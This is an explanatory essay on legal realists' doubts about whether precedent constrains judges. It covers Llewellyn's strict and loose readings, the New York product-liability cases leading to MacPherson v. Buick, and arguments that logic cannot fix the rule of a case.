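# Legal realist skepticism about whether precedent constrains judges

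## What does it mean to say that a precedent binds a judge?

Legal realism was a movement of American law professors, practicing lawyers and judges, at its height in the 1920s and 1930s, who studied what courts do and doubted that the rules in law books explain it. Much of their doubt was about precedents, which are past decisions that lawyers expect later courts to follow in relevantly similar cases. In countries whose law descends from England's, large parts of the law appear in no statute, and judges find them in reports of past cases. Their opinions cite many of these cases and usually read as though the cases had led the judge to the result. The realists thought this impression largely false. They argued that a judge can often read a past case narrowly enough to avoid following it or broadly enough to rely on it, so the case explains much less of the decision than the opinion suggests.

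### A stolen bicycle

An invented dispute can illustrate most of the basic terms used to discuss precedent. Moss leaves her bicycle with Pell, who repairs bicycles for a living. Pell leaves it overnight in an unlocked yard, and a thief takes it. Moss sues, and the supreme court of their state orders Pell to pay. The judges explain that anyone who takes charge of another person's goods for pay must guard them with reasonable care. They add that they might decide differently if a neighbor had kept the bicycle as a favor.

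The statement about taking charge of goods for pay is the holding, the part of the decision that binds later courts. English lawyers call it the ratio decidendi, or ratio for short. The remark about the neighbor is a dictum because the court did not need it to decide Pell's case, and later courts may disregard it.

The line between the two is less clear than it looks. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is always broader than the result it supports. To decide the lawsuit, the court needed to say only that Pell must pay Moss. "Anyone who takes charge of goods for pay" goes further than that, but without some such general statement nobody could use the case as a precedent. So a system of precedent depends on words that were not strictly needed to decide the cases in which they appear.

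A year later, a trial judge in the same state hears a claim against Quill, another repairer. Quill's shop has a sign warning that the yard has no lock. His customer read the sign, left her bicycle anyway and lost it. Because the supreme court ranks above the trial judge, *Moss v. Pell* is a vertical precedent for her. She has to follow it even if she disagrees with it, unless she distinguishes it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way said to matter. The judge might rule that a customer who knew about the missing lock accepted the risk.

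Distinguishing a precedent has formal limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the new ruling must keep all the conditions in the old one and add to them, and the narrowed rule must still support the result in the old case. The ruling for Quill meets these requirements, since Moss never saw a sign. The trial judge must therefore follow *Moss v. Pell* or distinguish it. She may not declare it a mistake and decide as if it did not exist.

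The supreme court itself may do that. Its own earlier decisions, and those of courts of equal rank, are horizontal precedent. Under stare decisis, the doctrine that courts should stand by what courts have decided, the judges should follow *Moss v. Pell* even if all of them joined the court after it was decided. But they have the power to overrule it, just as the United States Supreme Court in 1954 rejected its earlier approval of racially separate public facilities. They are not supposed to do so merely because they disagree with the decision. As Schauer notes, a court that overruled every decision it thought wrong would have no doctrine of stare decisis. The Supreme Court therefore asks for a "special justification" before overruling a precedent.

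A precedent binds a judge when she must follow it even if she thinks it is wrong, which is an odd thing to ask of anyone. A lower court must follow a higher court's decisions because the higher court has authority over it. The reasons for a court to follow its own past decisions are less obvious, and the English reformer Jeremy Bentham dismissed the practice as acting without reason. The usual defense is that people make plans around settled law. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a question than to settle it correctly.

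### The picture the realists attacked

On the orthodox account, a decided case supplies a rule and the next decision follows from it. The judge establishes the facts, finds the holding that covers them and applies it. In his lecture *Precedent in English Law* (2024), Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, calls this the "rule theory of precedent" and traces it to Bentham and his follower John Austin, who held that judges make rules much as a legislature does.

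The theory of binding precedent is younger than the practice of citing cases. In 1672 an English chief justice, Sir John Vaughan, wrote that a judge who thought an earlier judgment mistaken ought not to repeat it, because that would wrong one person on the ground that another had already been wronged. English courts became strict about following precedent in the nineteenth century, as a proper hierarchy of appeal courts developed. By 1898 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, had confirmed that it could not depart from its own decisions, and it kept to that rule until 1966.

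American lawyers had also inherited an older belief that judges discover the law and never make it. When Oliver Wendell Holmes, the judge the realists most admired, was writing in the late nineteenth century, most of the profession, as Schauer describes it, thought the law grew largely by deduction from one case to the next. People who disagreed about whether judges made or found the rules could still agree that the law came before the result. Writers now call this picture formalism, a word that covers both deciding by the stated law alone and the theory that judges do so. The realists doubted that stated legal rules determine or explain decisions, a view called rule skepticism.

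In the realists' own day, English lawyers held the orthodox view very firmly. Goodhart (1930), in *Case Law in England and America*, set out the English doctrine in its strict form and reported that a search of English legal periodicals since 1900 had found no article or note by an English lawyer criticizing it. But the same lecture gives examples of American courts treating their own past decisions with a freedom that would have shocked an English judge. Ohio's supreme court wrote that a decided case "is worth as much as it weighs in reason and righteousness" when it discarded a rule that had stood since 1825.

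The realists objected to how judges explained their results in the many opinions that still presented a decision as the consequence of earlier ones. They were not rebelling against strict obedience to precedent at the top of their own court system, where it had already loosened.

### Who the realists were

The legal realists were united more by doubt that precedent constrains judges than by a common doctrine, and they came to that doubt from different jobs. Karl Llewellyn (1893–1962) taught at Columbia Law School from 1925 to 1951 and then at Chicago. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), written for first-year students, he said that lawyers take a strict view of precedents they dislike and a loose view of those they like. Herman Oliphant (1884–1939) taught at Chicago, Columbia and Johns Hopkins before becoming chief counsel of the US Treasury. He urged scholars to study how judges respond to facts.

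Jerome Frank (1889–1957) was a corporate lawyer who had recently undergone six months of psychoanalysis when he published *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and spent his last sixteen years as a federal appeals judge. Felix Cohen (1907–1953), a philosopher by training, worked as a lawyer in the Department of the Interior and attacked legal concepts that he thought explained nothing about the decisions in which they appeared. Max Radin (1880–1950), a law professor at Berkeley, argued that when several legal categories fit the same facts, a judge tends to pick the one that leads to the result he wants.

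### What counts as constraint

When people say that a judge "follows" a case, they may mean either that the judge learns from it or that the judge obeys it. The realists' argument is hard to assess without separating these two meanings. Schauer illustrates the first with someone who boils an egg for six minutes, likes the result and does the same next time. That person repeats the six minutes because he has learned that it is the right time, not because he is obeying his earlier choice.

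A precedent constrains a judge, in the sense used here, when its standing as a precedent leads to a decision the judge would not otherwise have made. Suppose a judge in another state reads a New Jersey decision that refused to hold a car buyer to a signed waiver of his warranty, finds it convincing, and rules the same way. The decision has changed her mind, as a book on economics might have done, but it has not bound her. It does constrain a New Jersey trial judge who reads the same opinion and still thinks people should keep to what they sign, but rules for the buyer because a higher court made the decision.

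Citing a welcome precedent is therefore no evidence of constraint, which matters for everything the realists said. A judge who wants Moss's successors to win will cite *Moss v. Pell*, and so will a judge who thinks the case foolish but feels obliged to apply it. Their opinions might match word for word, though only the second judge would have ruled differently had the case never existed. Counting citations cannot distinguish the judge who was constrained from the one who was not.

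Judges provide better evidence when they record their disagreement with a precedent they follow. Goodhart found six cases in a single volume of English reports from 1926 in which at least one judge said he might have decided differently but for an earlier decision. In one of them, the Lord Chief Justice complained that he had to expound a view he would not have taken if the question had been open.

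Justice Potter Stewart is an American example. He dissented in 1965 when the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives. In 1973, in *Roe v. Wade*, he voted with the majority for a right to abortion because he now accepted the contraception decision as binding. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, thinks the vote makes sense only if it was largely the product of a precedent that Stewart had opposed. A judge who expects to be blamed for a ruling has good reason to say that precedent required it, so such statements need some care. Stewart's is harder to dismiss because he had published his disagreement with the precedent eight years before he had to vote against his own view.

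The definition is also easiest to apply to judges with strong opinions, and on plenty of questions judges have none. Schauer doubts that many of them care about the finer points of the federal pesticide statute, and suspects that on such matters they may consult the law without leaning either way. A judge like that who follows a precedent might have decided otherwise without it, but she could hardly say so herself. Constraint may therefore be common in dull cases where nobody can see it, and a researcher who looks only for reluctant judges will miss it.

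### Four claims that sound like one

"Precedent does not really bind judges" can mean at least four things:

- (a) Legal doctrine licenses opposite readings of the same case.
- (b) Logic does not fix which rule a case stands for.
- (c) Judges reach their results before they consult precedents.
- (d) Precedents do not in fact change outcomes.

Claim (a) is about professional norms, meaning what a judge can do with a past case without other lawyers calling it an error. These norms can leave a judge a lot of freedom. Leggatt recalls that Lord Denning, faced with a House of Lords decision he disliked, said that it concerned a paint shop and might bind their Lordships if another such paint shop turned up, but was binding for nothing else.

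Claim (b) would hold even in a profession that forbade this sort of thing. Pell's liability is consistent with a rule about bicycle repairers, a rule about everyone who holds goods for pay, and a rule about unlocked yards, and the facts and result are not enough to determine which of these is the rule of the case. Lawyers could adopt a convention for settling this. They might agree, for instance, that the exact words of the earlier court count as the rule, a position that Schauer attributes to the legal theorist Larry Alexander. The rule would then be fixed by doctrine, though still not by logic. It is just as conceivable that a court could state its rule unambiguously and custom would still allow the next judge to narrow it.

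Claim (c), unlike these two, is about a judge's thinking. Suppose the trial judge feels from the first page of the file that Quill should win. She tries to write an opinion distinguishing *Moss v. Pell*, cannot produce one she would sign, and finds for the customer. She started with a result and the precedent still changed it, so (c) is true of her and (d) is false.

Judges might read the law reports before forming any view and still decide every case as they would have without reading them, because the judges who wrote the old decisions had the same schooling and much the same sense of fairness. For these judges, (d) is true and (c) is false. And (a) does not guarantee (d) either, because the freedom to limit a case to its paint shop facts has no effect if the judge never thinks to use it.

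Schauer reduces the realist view of judging to the hypothesis that most judges prefer an outcome before they consult the formal law, and that in a messy common-law system they will rarely fail to find respectable legal support for it. The first claim alone does not show that precedent fails to constrain judges, since even the realists' opponents knew that judges often want results the law will not support. If the second claim is also true, precedent will rarely keep judges from the outcomes they prefer. Both claims are empirical, and whether they hold may depend on the court or type of dispute. The studies of Supreme Court votes that best support claim (d) examine a court that mostly picks its own cases, and picks hard ones.

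Few realists held the strongest form of all four. Frank probably came closest, since he thought that most of what moves a judge is peculiar to the person and the occasion. Llewellyn's description of legal rules as "pretty playthings" is still quoted, but he largely took it back in a later edition. Even in 1930 he confined his argument to disputes worth fighting over, and he thought the range of defensible outcomes in those was often quite limited. In his 1928 address "A Return to Stare Decisis", Oliphant argued that past decisions could guide judges well if they looked at what the earlier courts had done with the facts in front of them and paid less attention to those courts' stated reasons.

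## How can the same case be read strictly and loosely?

In the lectures of *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn gave the best-known argument that legal doctrine permits opposite readings of one case. He told his students that he would rely more on what judges had done about precedent than on what they had said about it. He saw value in following past cases, both because it saves officials, like everyone else, the effort of solving a problem twice and because it gives a new judge the experience of older ones. But judges who were supposed to repeat the past had changed the law a great deal. Llewellyn explained this by saying that lawyers have two doctrines of precedent and talk as if they had one.

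### The strict view and the loose view

Llewellyn's strict view rests on the principle that a judge has no power to decide a question that is not before her. A later judge can use this principle to narrow an earlier decision. She re-examines the facts of the old case and the procedural question it raised, works out how much was really in dispute, and holds that the earlier court decided only that much, whatever it announced. If she narrows the case far enough, only its facts are left. Lawyers call this "confining the case to its particular facts", and Llewellyn parodied it as a rule that "holds only of redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars." A judge who goes that far has in effect overruled the case. Llewellyn thought that only a somewhat absurd convention against saying that an earlier court was wrong kept her from admitting it.

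A judge who reads a case loosely treats the earlier court as having decided every point on which it chose to rest the case, no matter how broad the statement was or how little the facts called for it. Judges often treat dicta the same way, and at the extreme they argue entirely from sentences in past opinions without looking at the disputes that prompted them.

*Moss v. Pell*, the invented case of the bicycle stolen from a repairer's yard, can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, it concerns a paid bicycle repairer who leaves a customer's bicycle overnight in an unlocked yard. On a loose reading, it concerns anyone who takes charge of goods for pay, so a judge could apply it to a cloakroom or a grain warehouse without considering how either resembles a bicycle shop. She might also treat the remark about the helpful neighbor as settled law.

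Llewellyn claimed that when two advocates disagree about a precedent, neither is wrong. Lawyers regard both the strict and the loose view as legitimate, even though the two contradict each other when applied to the same precedent. A judge can use the strict view to discard some old cases and the loose view to build on others in the same opinion, and no one will accuse her of error. This claim goes further than the familiar fact that advocates argue both sides of a case, since one of them may simply be wrong. Llewellyn supported it by describing the practice of the most respected courts, but he gave no counts.

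He therefore advised students to read every case twice, once for its maximum value as a precedent and once for its minimum. The maximum is the most that a later court could fairly make the case stand for if it welcomed the case. The minimum is what a later court could not avoid following even if it wanted to. A student who knows both can argue for either side. To predict which value a court will choose, the student also needs to know something about the judges, the trend of their decisions and the line of business involved.

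Llewellyn concluded that "in most doubtful cases" the precedents are ambiguous until the court has decided whether it welcomes them. He needed that qualification because his question about the minimum would make no sense if a skilled judge could always reduce the minimum to nothing.

The strict reading also takes more skill than the loose one. Anyone can find a broad sentence in an old opinion and apply it, but limiting a case to its facts takes close analysis, and Llewellyn thought that only sharp legal minds could do it. He inferred that precedent binds only weak judges, who lack the skill to distinguish a bad decision. He thought this a rather good arrangement, and part of the answer to the old complaint that precedent forces able judges to repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

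The claim that precedent binds weak judges more than skilled ones is a guess, and probably an exaggerated one. A weak judge can still use the loose view to extend a welcome precedent as far as any other judge could. He also doesn't have to invent his own distinctions, because the lawyer who wants one will put it in a brief. Llewellyn himself later complained that legal theory nearly ignored the role of advocates.

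### Seven ways to find the rule of a case

By 1938 Llewellyn no longer thought that two views were enough. In *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law of Contract* (1938), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he listed seven relations between a past case and its rule. He said that each of them was correct if a court chose to use it:

1. The rule is the ground on which the court expressly rested its decision.
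2. The rule is broad enough to include any general theory of an institution that the court laid down, such as that a company director is a trustee.
3. The rule is any principle that was necessary to the decision, whether or not the court stated it.
4. The rule goes no further than what was necessary to the decision, whatever the court chose to rest on.
5. The rule is what some later court or legal encyclopedia has said it is, accurately or not.
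6. The rule is anything the court said, even in an obvious dictum.
7. Nothing can be the rule unless someone has put it into quotable words.

The fourth relation is the strict view, and the sixth is the loosest form of the loose view. The third is less familiar but can be surprisingly powerful. Llewellyn's example is a Minnesota judge who welcomed an earlier decision and treated it as settling a point that the earlier court had carefully left open. The judge could say that the earlier court must have decided the point because it was necessary to the result.

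Llewellyn expected readers to object that at least the last three relations were bad law and a mark of incompetence. He replied that lawyers plainly work this way. They cite encyclopedias for "the rule", they hunt desperately for quotable language, and good and poor lawyers alike feel that a new formulation is risky even when it fits past decisions perfectly. He also recalled a judge of the Connecticut Supreme Court who preferred a Connecticut dictum to a holding from almost any other state.

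Whether this answers the objection depends on what "correct" means. Llewellyn took legal doctrine to be a description of what authoritative courts do, and do effectively. On that definition, a common practice cannot be a mistake. Someone who thinks courts can be wrong about their own doctrine would strike the last three relations from the list. But this would not save the orthodox view, because the first and fourth relations already conflict. A court's stated ground is often wider than its decision required, and few lawyers would call it incompetent either to rely on the full stated ground or to limit the case to what the decision required.

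In a footnote, Llewellyn added a further relation that he found much harder to state. Sometimes the rule depends on what he called the "artifacts" of a case, meaning the facts as the court described them after interpreting them. Suppose a man sells a farmer's horses and keeps part of the price. If the court calls him the farmer's agent, that description also settles most of what he owes. A later judge facing almost the same events can then set the case aside by saying it was "a case of an agency". Llewellyn complained that such labels draw attention away from what the earlier court did with the dispute.

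Lawyers have so many ways to find a rule that they need some means of choosing among the results, and Llewellyn thought that doctrine gave them "no clear criterion at all". He said that in the long run they all use one test, which is how future cases will come out. If that is moderately clear, an accurate statement of it is the rule, even if the rule is foolish and the courts recite a different one. He gave the example of promises to make gifts, which courts regularly declared unenforceable and then enforced in the case before them. If they did so in a consistent pattern, a description of that pattern was the real rule.

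This test helps a lawyer advise a client, but it is not much use to a judge, who cannot settle a case by predicting what she will do. Llewellyn recognized this problem and thought that a consistent pattern in past decisions should guide both the judge and the lawyer. If there is no pattern, the lawyer can only gamble on what the court will find wise, and the judge has to look for a wise rule.

He also distinguished what judges may do from what they are likely to do. He wrote that many readings are permissible "in the most settled field", but that the probable ones cover a much narrower range. Readers can easily overlook this point because the article gives so many examples of judges' freedom. In 1960 he wrote a long book about why the range is narrow.

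### From a jar of poison to a Buick

In a series of New York decisions on defective products, judges used most of these techniques on the same few precedents. When the series began, courts held that someone who carelessly made or sold a product was liable only to the person who bought it from him. Anyone else lacked privity, the lawyers' term for this direct link to the seller. The leading authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case from 1842. A contractor had promised the postmaster general to keep a mail coach in repair. The coach broke down and lamed its driver, who could not sue because the contractor had promised him nothing.

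In the first New York case, Winchester's business labeled a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. Winchester sold it to one druggist, who sold it to another, who sold some to Mary Ann Thomas's husband. She took a dose and nearly died. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*, a jury awarded $800. The state's highest court upheld the verdict even though Winchester had never dealt with the Thomases.

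In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), Chief Judge Ruggles gave more than one reason for holding Winchester liable. Winchester's negligence had "put human life in imminent danger", and death or serious injury was its natural and almost inevitable consequence. Ruggles also said that if Mrs. Thomas had died, the man who prepared the jar would have been guilty of manslaughter. To show that he was leaving the general rule alone, he gave the example of a man who carelessly builds a wagon and sells it to a buyer who resells it. If the wagon overturns and hurts someone who later hired it, the builder is not liable. Judge Gardiner agreed with the result only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without marking it as poison.

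So from the day of the decision, there were at least three possible rules: one about unmarked poison, one about negligence that would be criminal if it killed someone, and one about any negligence that puts life in imminent danger.

In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), the court read the belladonna decision narrowly. A manufacturer had sold a cast-iron balance wheel for a circular saw after pointing out its defects to the buyer. Five years later the wheel flew apart and killed a neighbor who was using the saw. Judge Hunt rejected the claim. He wrote that the belladonna decision was "based upon the idea" that the negligent sale of poison was an indictable offense. Poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles were dangerous in their nature, he said, and an iron wheel was no more so than a chair. Hunt read the holding strictly, but in the same opinion he treated the dictum loosely by relying on Ruggles's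 example of the wagon, which Ruggles had not needed to decide a case about poison.

Three years later, *Losee v. Clute* (1873) dealt with a steam boiler that had exploded and damaged a neighboring owner's property. There was evidence that the makers had built it badly, knowing that it would stand near houses and shops and that an explosion would probably kill people. The claim looks strong under the broad words of the 1852 decision. Lott dismissed those words in one sentence, saying that Hunt's opinion clearly showed they did not apply. This is the fifth relation on Llewellyn's list, in which the rule of a case is whatever a later court has said it is. Lott gave more attention to the fact that the buyer had tested the boiler, accepted it and used it for about three months.

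The court changed direction in *Devlin v. Smith* (1882). Stevenson had built a ninety-foot scaffold for a painting contractor, and one of the contractor's workmen died when it gave way. Rapallo went back to the passage about the wagon, where Ruggles had let the builder off for two reasons: an accident to a stranger was not a natural and necessary consequence of building a wagon badly, and building one badly was not imminently dangerous to life. Rapallo turned these reasons into tests, applied them to the scaffold and found that neither excused Stevenson. He did not mention crime, which Hunt had treated as the basis of the whole decision.

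Rapallo could draw on another scaffold case, but the defendant in that case had put up the scaffold on its own land, and the earlier court had relied on this fact. Rapallo thought the result could stand without it, so he left it out of the case's rule, though it might have confined the case.

In *Statler v. George A. Ray Manufacturing Co.* (1909), a coffee urn had exploded in a hotel and scalded the plaintiff. In the court below, the New York Appellate Division, a judge had said in 1908 that a steam boiler very nearly belonged on the list with poison and gunpowder. Hiscock, writing for the highest court, held that a manufacturer could be liable to a stranger for such an "inherently dangerous" appliance, and said that a list of authorities had settled the question. He cited the poison and scaffold cases but left out the wheel and boiler cases, although the urn was itself heated by steam. In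 the same year, the judge in *Wilson v. Williams* had to decide whether a medicine called Kascara Kathartics fell under the 1852 decision. He described that decision as a rule about people who negligently sell a poisonous drug as a harmless medicine.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and it collapsed while he was in it because the spokes of one wheel were made of bad wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Cardozo held the manufacturer liable, and his opinion could illustrate Llewellyn's lectures.

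In *MacPherson v. Buick*, Cardozo kept the principle of the poison case but not all its examples, some of which, he said, "might be rejected to-day". The wagon was the obvious one to reject, since it was the closest of Ruggles's examples to a car. Cardozo said that the case of the exploding boiler "must be confined to its special facts", and pointed out that the buyer had tested the boiler. He distinguished *Winterbottom v. Wright* because the defendant there had not made the coach. He accepted that the scaffold and urn cases might have extended the old rule, but said that if so, the court was "committed to the extension".

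Cardozo read the cases he liked generously. He wrote that the court had held the scaffold builder liable, when it had only ordered a new trial and left his negligence to a jury. He wrote that it had also held the maker of the urn liable, when it had reversed the plaintiff's judgment because of evidentiary errors. The sentence he quoted as the court's own comes from Hiscock's summary of the plaintiff's argument. Hiscock went on to accept that argument and said the judges would otherwise have upheld the judgment, so Cardozo did not distort what they had thought. But a judge who disliked the urn case could have used these details to read it strictly.

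Cardozo drew a new rule from this material. A manufacturer must make a product carefully if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when made negligently, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, using mostly the same cases. He treated the wagon example as settled law. He argued that the scaffold came within the exception only because the court had thought scaffolds inherently dangerous, and the trial judge had told the jury that cars were not. He quoted Hiscock's opinion about the urn as a clear statement of this limit. Bartlett had joined that opinion in 1909, but Hiscock now voted with Cardozo, so the two judges disagreed about what it meant.

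Cardozo and Bartlett also chose different facts to mention. Cardozo wrote that the car could go fifty miles an hour, while Bartlett wrote that it was going eight, no faster than a carriage, and that the supplier had sold Buick eighty thousand wheels without a previous failure of this kind.

### Levi's moving categories

Edward Levi, a University of Chicago law professor and later U.S. attorney general, used these cases as his main example of judge-made law in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He described legal reasoning as reasoning by example. A judge notices a likeness between an old case and a new one, states the rule she finds in the old case, and applies it to the new one. The likeness matters most, and she is free to dismiss a fact the earlier judge thought important. Each new case changes what belongs in the category the rule covers, so the rule changes as judges apply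 it.

Levi thought that such categories go through a cycle. Judges first look for a word that covers the cases, as they did with "imminently dangerous" in the 1850s. The word then becomes fixed, and for a while they argue about which objects it covers. Eventually the list becomes so hard to defend that the category breaks down. By 1909 New York's list of dangerous things included a coffee urn but not a steam boiler. In 1916 Cardozo asked what would happen if someone made the product badly, instead of what kind of thing it was.

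"Dangerous instrument" is an example of an artifact in Llewellyn's sense. A court that applied the term to a wheel or an urn had usually already decided the case, even though the term sounds like a description of the object.

Levi did not regard any of this as a fault. He thought legal categories had to be ambiguous so that new ideas could enter the law, and that the contest between lawyers offering rival comparisons made the process fair. He also thought none of this could be avoided. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives a recent version of the reason in *Realism about Precedent* (*Leiter Reports*, 2022), an abstract on his blog. No two cases are identical, so a court that wants to treat them alike always has to choose the general categories under which they count as the same.

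Cardozo's decision soon received the same treatment. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) traces about thirty years of resistance to it in New York's middle-level appeal courts, which were bound to follow it. In *Hoenig v. Central Stamping Company* (1936), the state's highest court extended it to an ordinary household utensil. Crane dissented, arguing that this took the doctrine "entirely too far" and would make manufacturers pay for every broken handle on a coffee pot.

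These cases show that respected judges did what Llewellyn described, but they are poor evidence of how often judges do it. Levi and generations of teachers picked this line of decisions because the law changed so much over the course of it.

### Can a judge reach any result?

Suppose the belladonna decision were the only precedent. A man who carelessly sold another unmarked poison as a harmless medicine would be liable under the narrowest reading that any of the judges proposed, and so under the broader ones too. A hatter would not be liable under any of them if a hat he sold faded when the buyer's cousin wore it. A judge who can read the precedent strictly or loosely therefore has a choice only in cases where the readings give different results, such as those about boilers and cars.

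To show that a judge can decide as she likes, a skeptic must also show, at least, that there are many cases, with some on each side. Cardozo could write a persuasive opinion because he had the cases about the scaffold, the urn and the exploding bottle, and Bartlett could answer him because he had the wagon case and a row of decisions from other courts. Llewellyn accepted this in 1938, writing that a lawyer cannot use all the techniques at once on one precedent and one issue, but can use most of them across a body of cases. The lawyer can quote one opinion for its language, cite another only for its result, and distinguish a third as having been about a different issue.

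There must also be no rule about which technique to use on which case. If lawyers had agreed to read every precedent strictly, Cardozo would have had to treat the scaffold case as he treated the boiler case, and would have drawn from it only a rule about scaffolds. The traditional candidate for such a rule is the distinction between holding and dictum. Schauer notes that Kozel, a recent writer on precedent, still relies on it substantially, however much it troubled the realists. It would have helped in the New York cases, because neither Hunt nor Bartlett could then have relied on the dictum about the wagon. But it would not have settled whether the 1852 holding applied only to poison or to dangerous things in general.

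A critic of Llewellyn might say that judges do have a criterion, which is that a distinction needs a reason. Cardozo said it mattered in the boiler case that the buyer had tested the boiler. He did not confine the case to boilers, and his own rule covers things that people will use "without new tests". That rule fits the results of all the earlier New York cases described here. The buyer of the saw wheel knew about its defects and the buyer of the boiler had tested it, while nobody had checked the poison, the scaffold or the urn in a way that would have revealed the danger. Bartlett's rule fits less well, since it requires treating a steam urn as inherently dangerous but not a steam boiler.

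One of two permissible readings can still be better than the other. This limits the argument, though perhaps not by much. Three other judges joined Cardozo's opinion and one voted for his result, but no one thought Bartlett had made a professional blunder. It is also easier to find a rule that fits five results when one already knows them.

More precedents do not always give a judge more freedom, either. Later lawyers can stretch each new decision, but even its narrowest reading covers cases with the same facts. Before 1882 a New York judge could have held that a scaffold builder owed nothing to another employer's workmen. After that year's decision on those facts, she could not, unless the court overruled it. After 1916 a judge who disliked Cardozo's rule could still refuse to apply it to the company that had made the wheel, a question he had expressly left open. But she could not read his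 decision so narrowly that the maker of a car owed nothing to the dealer's customer when an uninspected wheel collapsed.

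## Does logic allow a case to stand for any rule?

A judge could read *MacPherson v. Buick* very narrowly without making a logical error. She could say that the decision makes carmakers liable only to customers named MacPherson, or only for accidents before 1916. Each rule fits the facts and produces Cardozo's result. No lawyer would accept either, but several realists argued that lawyers cannot justify their refusal by logic. Their argument rests on underdetermination, which means that conflicting rules fit the same decided cases.

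*Logic and Legal Realism* (Bloustein, 1964) describes the theory the realists were attacking. Traditional writers found the rule of a case by looking for a general statement from which, together with the facts, the judgment follows. But the result in the bicycle case, *Moss v. Pell*, follows just as validly from a rule about bicycle repairers as from one about everyone who takes charge of goods for pay.

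### A broken engagement and a broken wheel

Oliphant's example is a court that decides that a father is not liable for persuading his daughter to break off her engagement. Bloustein restates four of the rules that Oliphant thought the decision could stand for:

1. A father is not liable for persuading his daughter to break her engagement.
2. A parent is not liable for persuading a daughter to break her engagement.
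3. Nobody is liable for persuading someone to break an engagement.
4. A parent is not liable for persuading someone to break any kind of contract.

The last two rules on the list extend the father's case in different directions, so neither is simply a broader version of the other. The rule about all engagements protects a rival suitor who talks the daughter out of the marriage, but not a mother who persuades her son to walk out on his employer. The rule about parents and contracts does the reverse. A later judge who wants to generalize from the father's case therefore has to choose which way to generalize as well as how far.

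Real opinions sometimes contain more than one of these rules. In *Leonard v. Whetstone*, a 1903 Indiana decision, the judges held that a parent has "a perfect right" to advise a child about marrying. They then quoted a treatise in which Judge Cooley wrote that a third person who prevents a marriage generally commits no legal wrong. The first rule depends on what parents may do for their children, while the second depends on how the law treats engagements. A parent who had only given advice would win under either rule, so that parent's victory could not show which one the case stands for.

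Radin did the same with *MacPherson* in 1933. In Bloustein's account, he listed four rules, each broader than the last:

1. A manufacturer is liable to a user if the product is plainly and unavoidably dangerous.
2. A manufacturer is liable to a user if a defect could make the product dangerous.
3. A manufacturer is liable to a user if the product could conceivably hurt someone.
4. A manufacturer is liable to a user whatever the product is.

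A car is a manufactured product, a possible cause of injury, a thing that is dangerous if badly made, and arguably a dangerous thing in itself, so MacPherson would win under a rule covering any of these categories. Radin concluded that logic does not determine where a judge should stop generalizing. He wrote that a precedent is "merely the initiation of a process of generalization."

The narrowest of his four rules works only if a car is obviously dangerous, and the trial judge had told the jury that it was not. The broadest shows how much further this argument goes than Llewellyn's, because it might even help the cousin whose borrowed hat faded, who would have lost under every reading the New York judges proposed.

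### Cohen's general claim

In "The Ethical Basis of Legal Criticism" (1931), Felix Cohen generalized from such examples. As Bloustein quotes him, every finite set of decisions fits "an infinite number of different general rules". In each new case, the judge has to choose between rules that all fit the past decisions but lead to different results in the present one. Cohen thought that logic could not settle this choice and that the judge had to make it on ethical grounds.

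The logical part of the claim is easy to prove. A new case must have some feature that no past case had, if only its date. Given any rule that fits all the past decisions, we can write a second rule that is identical except that it gives the opposite result in cases with this feature. The second rule fits the past decisions just as well, since none of those cases had the feature, but it decides the new case the other way. Anyone can produce more such rules without limit by adding exceptions for cases that nobody has brought yet.

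The proof works for easy cases as well as hard ones, and it makes no difference how many precedents there are.

### Counting the rules

In a 1946 passage that Bloustein quotes, Julius Stone, a legal philosopher who worked in Australia, wrote that if a case has ten facts, as many general propositions will explain it as there are combinations of those facts.

The ten facts can come from *Moss v. Pell*, with the added detail that Moss was going to collect her bicycle the next day. Suppose a violinist now sues a repairer who left her violin overnight in an unlocked workshop, where a thief took it. Suppose also that the same court has already decided a case in which a neighbor was keeping someone's lawnmower in an unlocked shed as a favor and a thief took it. The court held that the neighbor did not have to pay.

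| Fact of *Moss v. Pell* | Violin case | Mower case |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's name is Moss | no | no |
| The thing is a bicycle | no | no |
| It is in a yard | no | no |
| The keeper repairs such things for a living | yes | no |
| The keeper is working for pay | yes | no |
| The keeper leaves it there overnight | yes | yes |
| There is no lock | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it | yes | yes |
| The owner had no warning | yes | yes |
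| The owner was to collect it the next day | yes | yes |

A rule of the form "whenever these facts are present, the owner wins" can include or omit each of the ten facts, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible selections. One of these is empty, so 1,023 rules of this form explain why Moss won.

A rule covers the violin case only if it requires none of the three facts that case lacks (the name Moss, a bicycle and a yard). The other seven facts yield 2^7 − 1 = 127 such rules. The remaining 896 rules each require at least one of those three facts. A judge who adopts one of these 896 is free to decide against the violinist, but is not required to.

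The mower case eliminates 2^5 − 1 = 31 of the 127 rules. These include only facts from the five shared by all three disputes, so they would have made the neighbor pay, contrary to the decision. The other 96 all mention the repairer's trade, his pay or both, so the judge has learned something definite from the mower case. But it eliminates none of the 896 rules that let her avoid the bicycle case altogether.

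These numbers are not odds. About half of the 1,023 rules mention the name Moss, and nobody would bet on those.

Stone added in 1959 that each fact can usually be stated at several levels of generality (quoted in Samek 1964, *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi*). A bicycle, for example, is also a vehicle and a movable thing. If a rule can omit each of the ten facts or state it at one of three levels, each fact has four options and there are 4^10 − 1 = 1,048,575 rules. Suppose the violin case matches the three missing facts only at the most general level. It involves a customer, a movable thing and a place the keeper uses. Then 131,071 of the rules cover it, or about one in eight, the same share as before. More levels of generality greatly increase the number of rules, but they don't necessarily make a precedent easier to escape.

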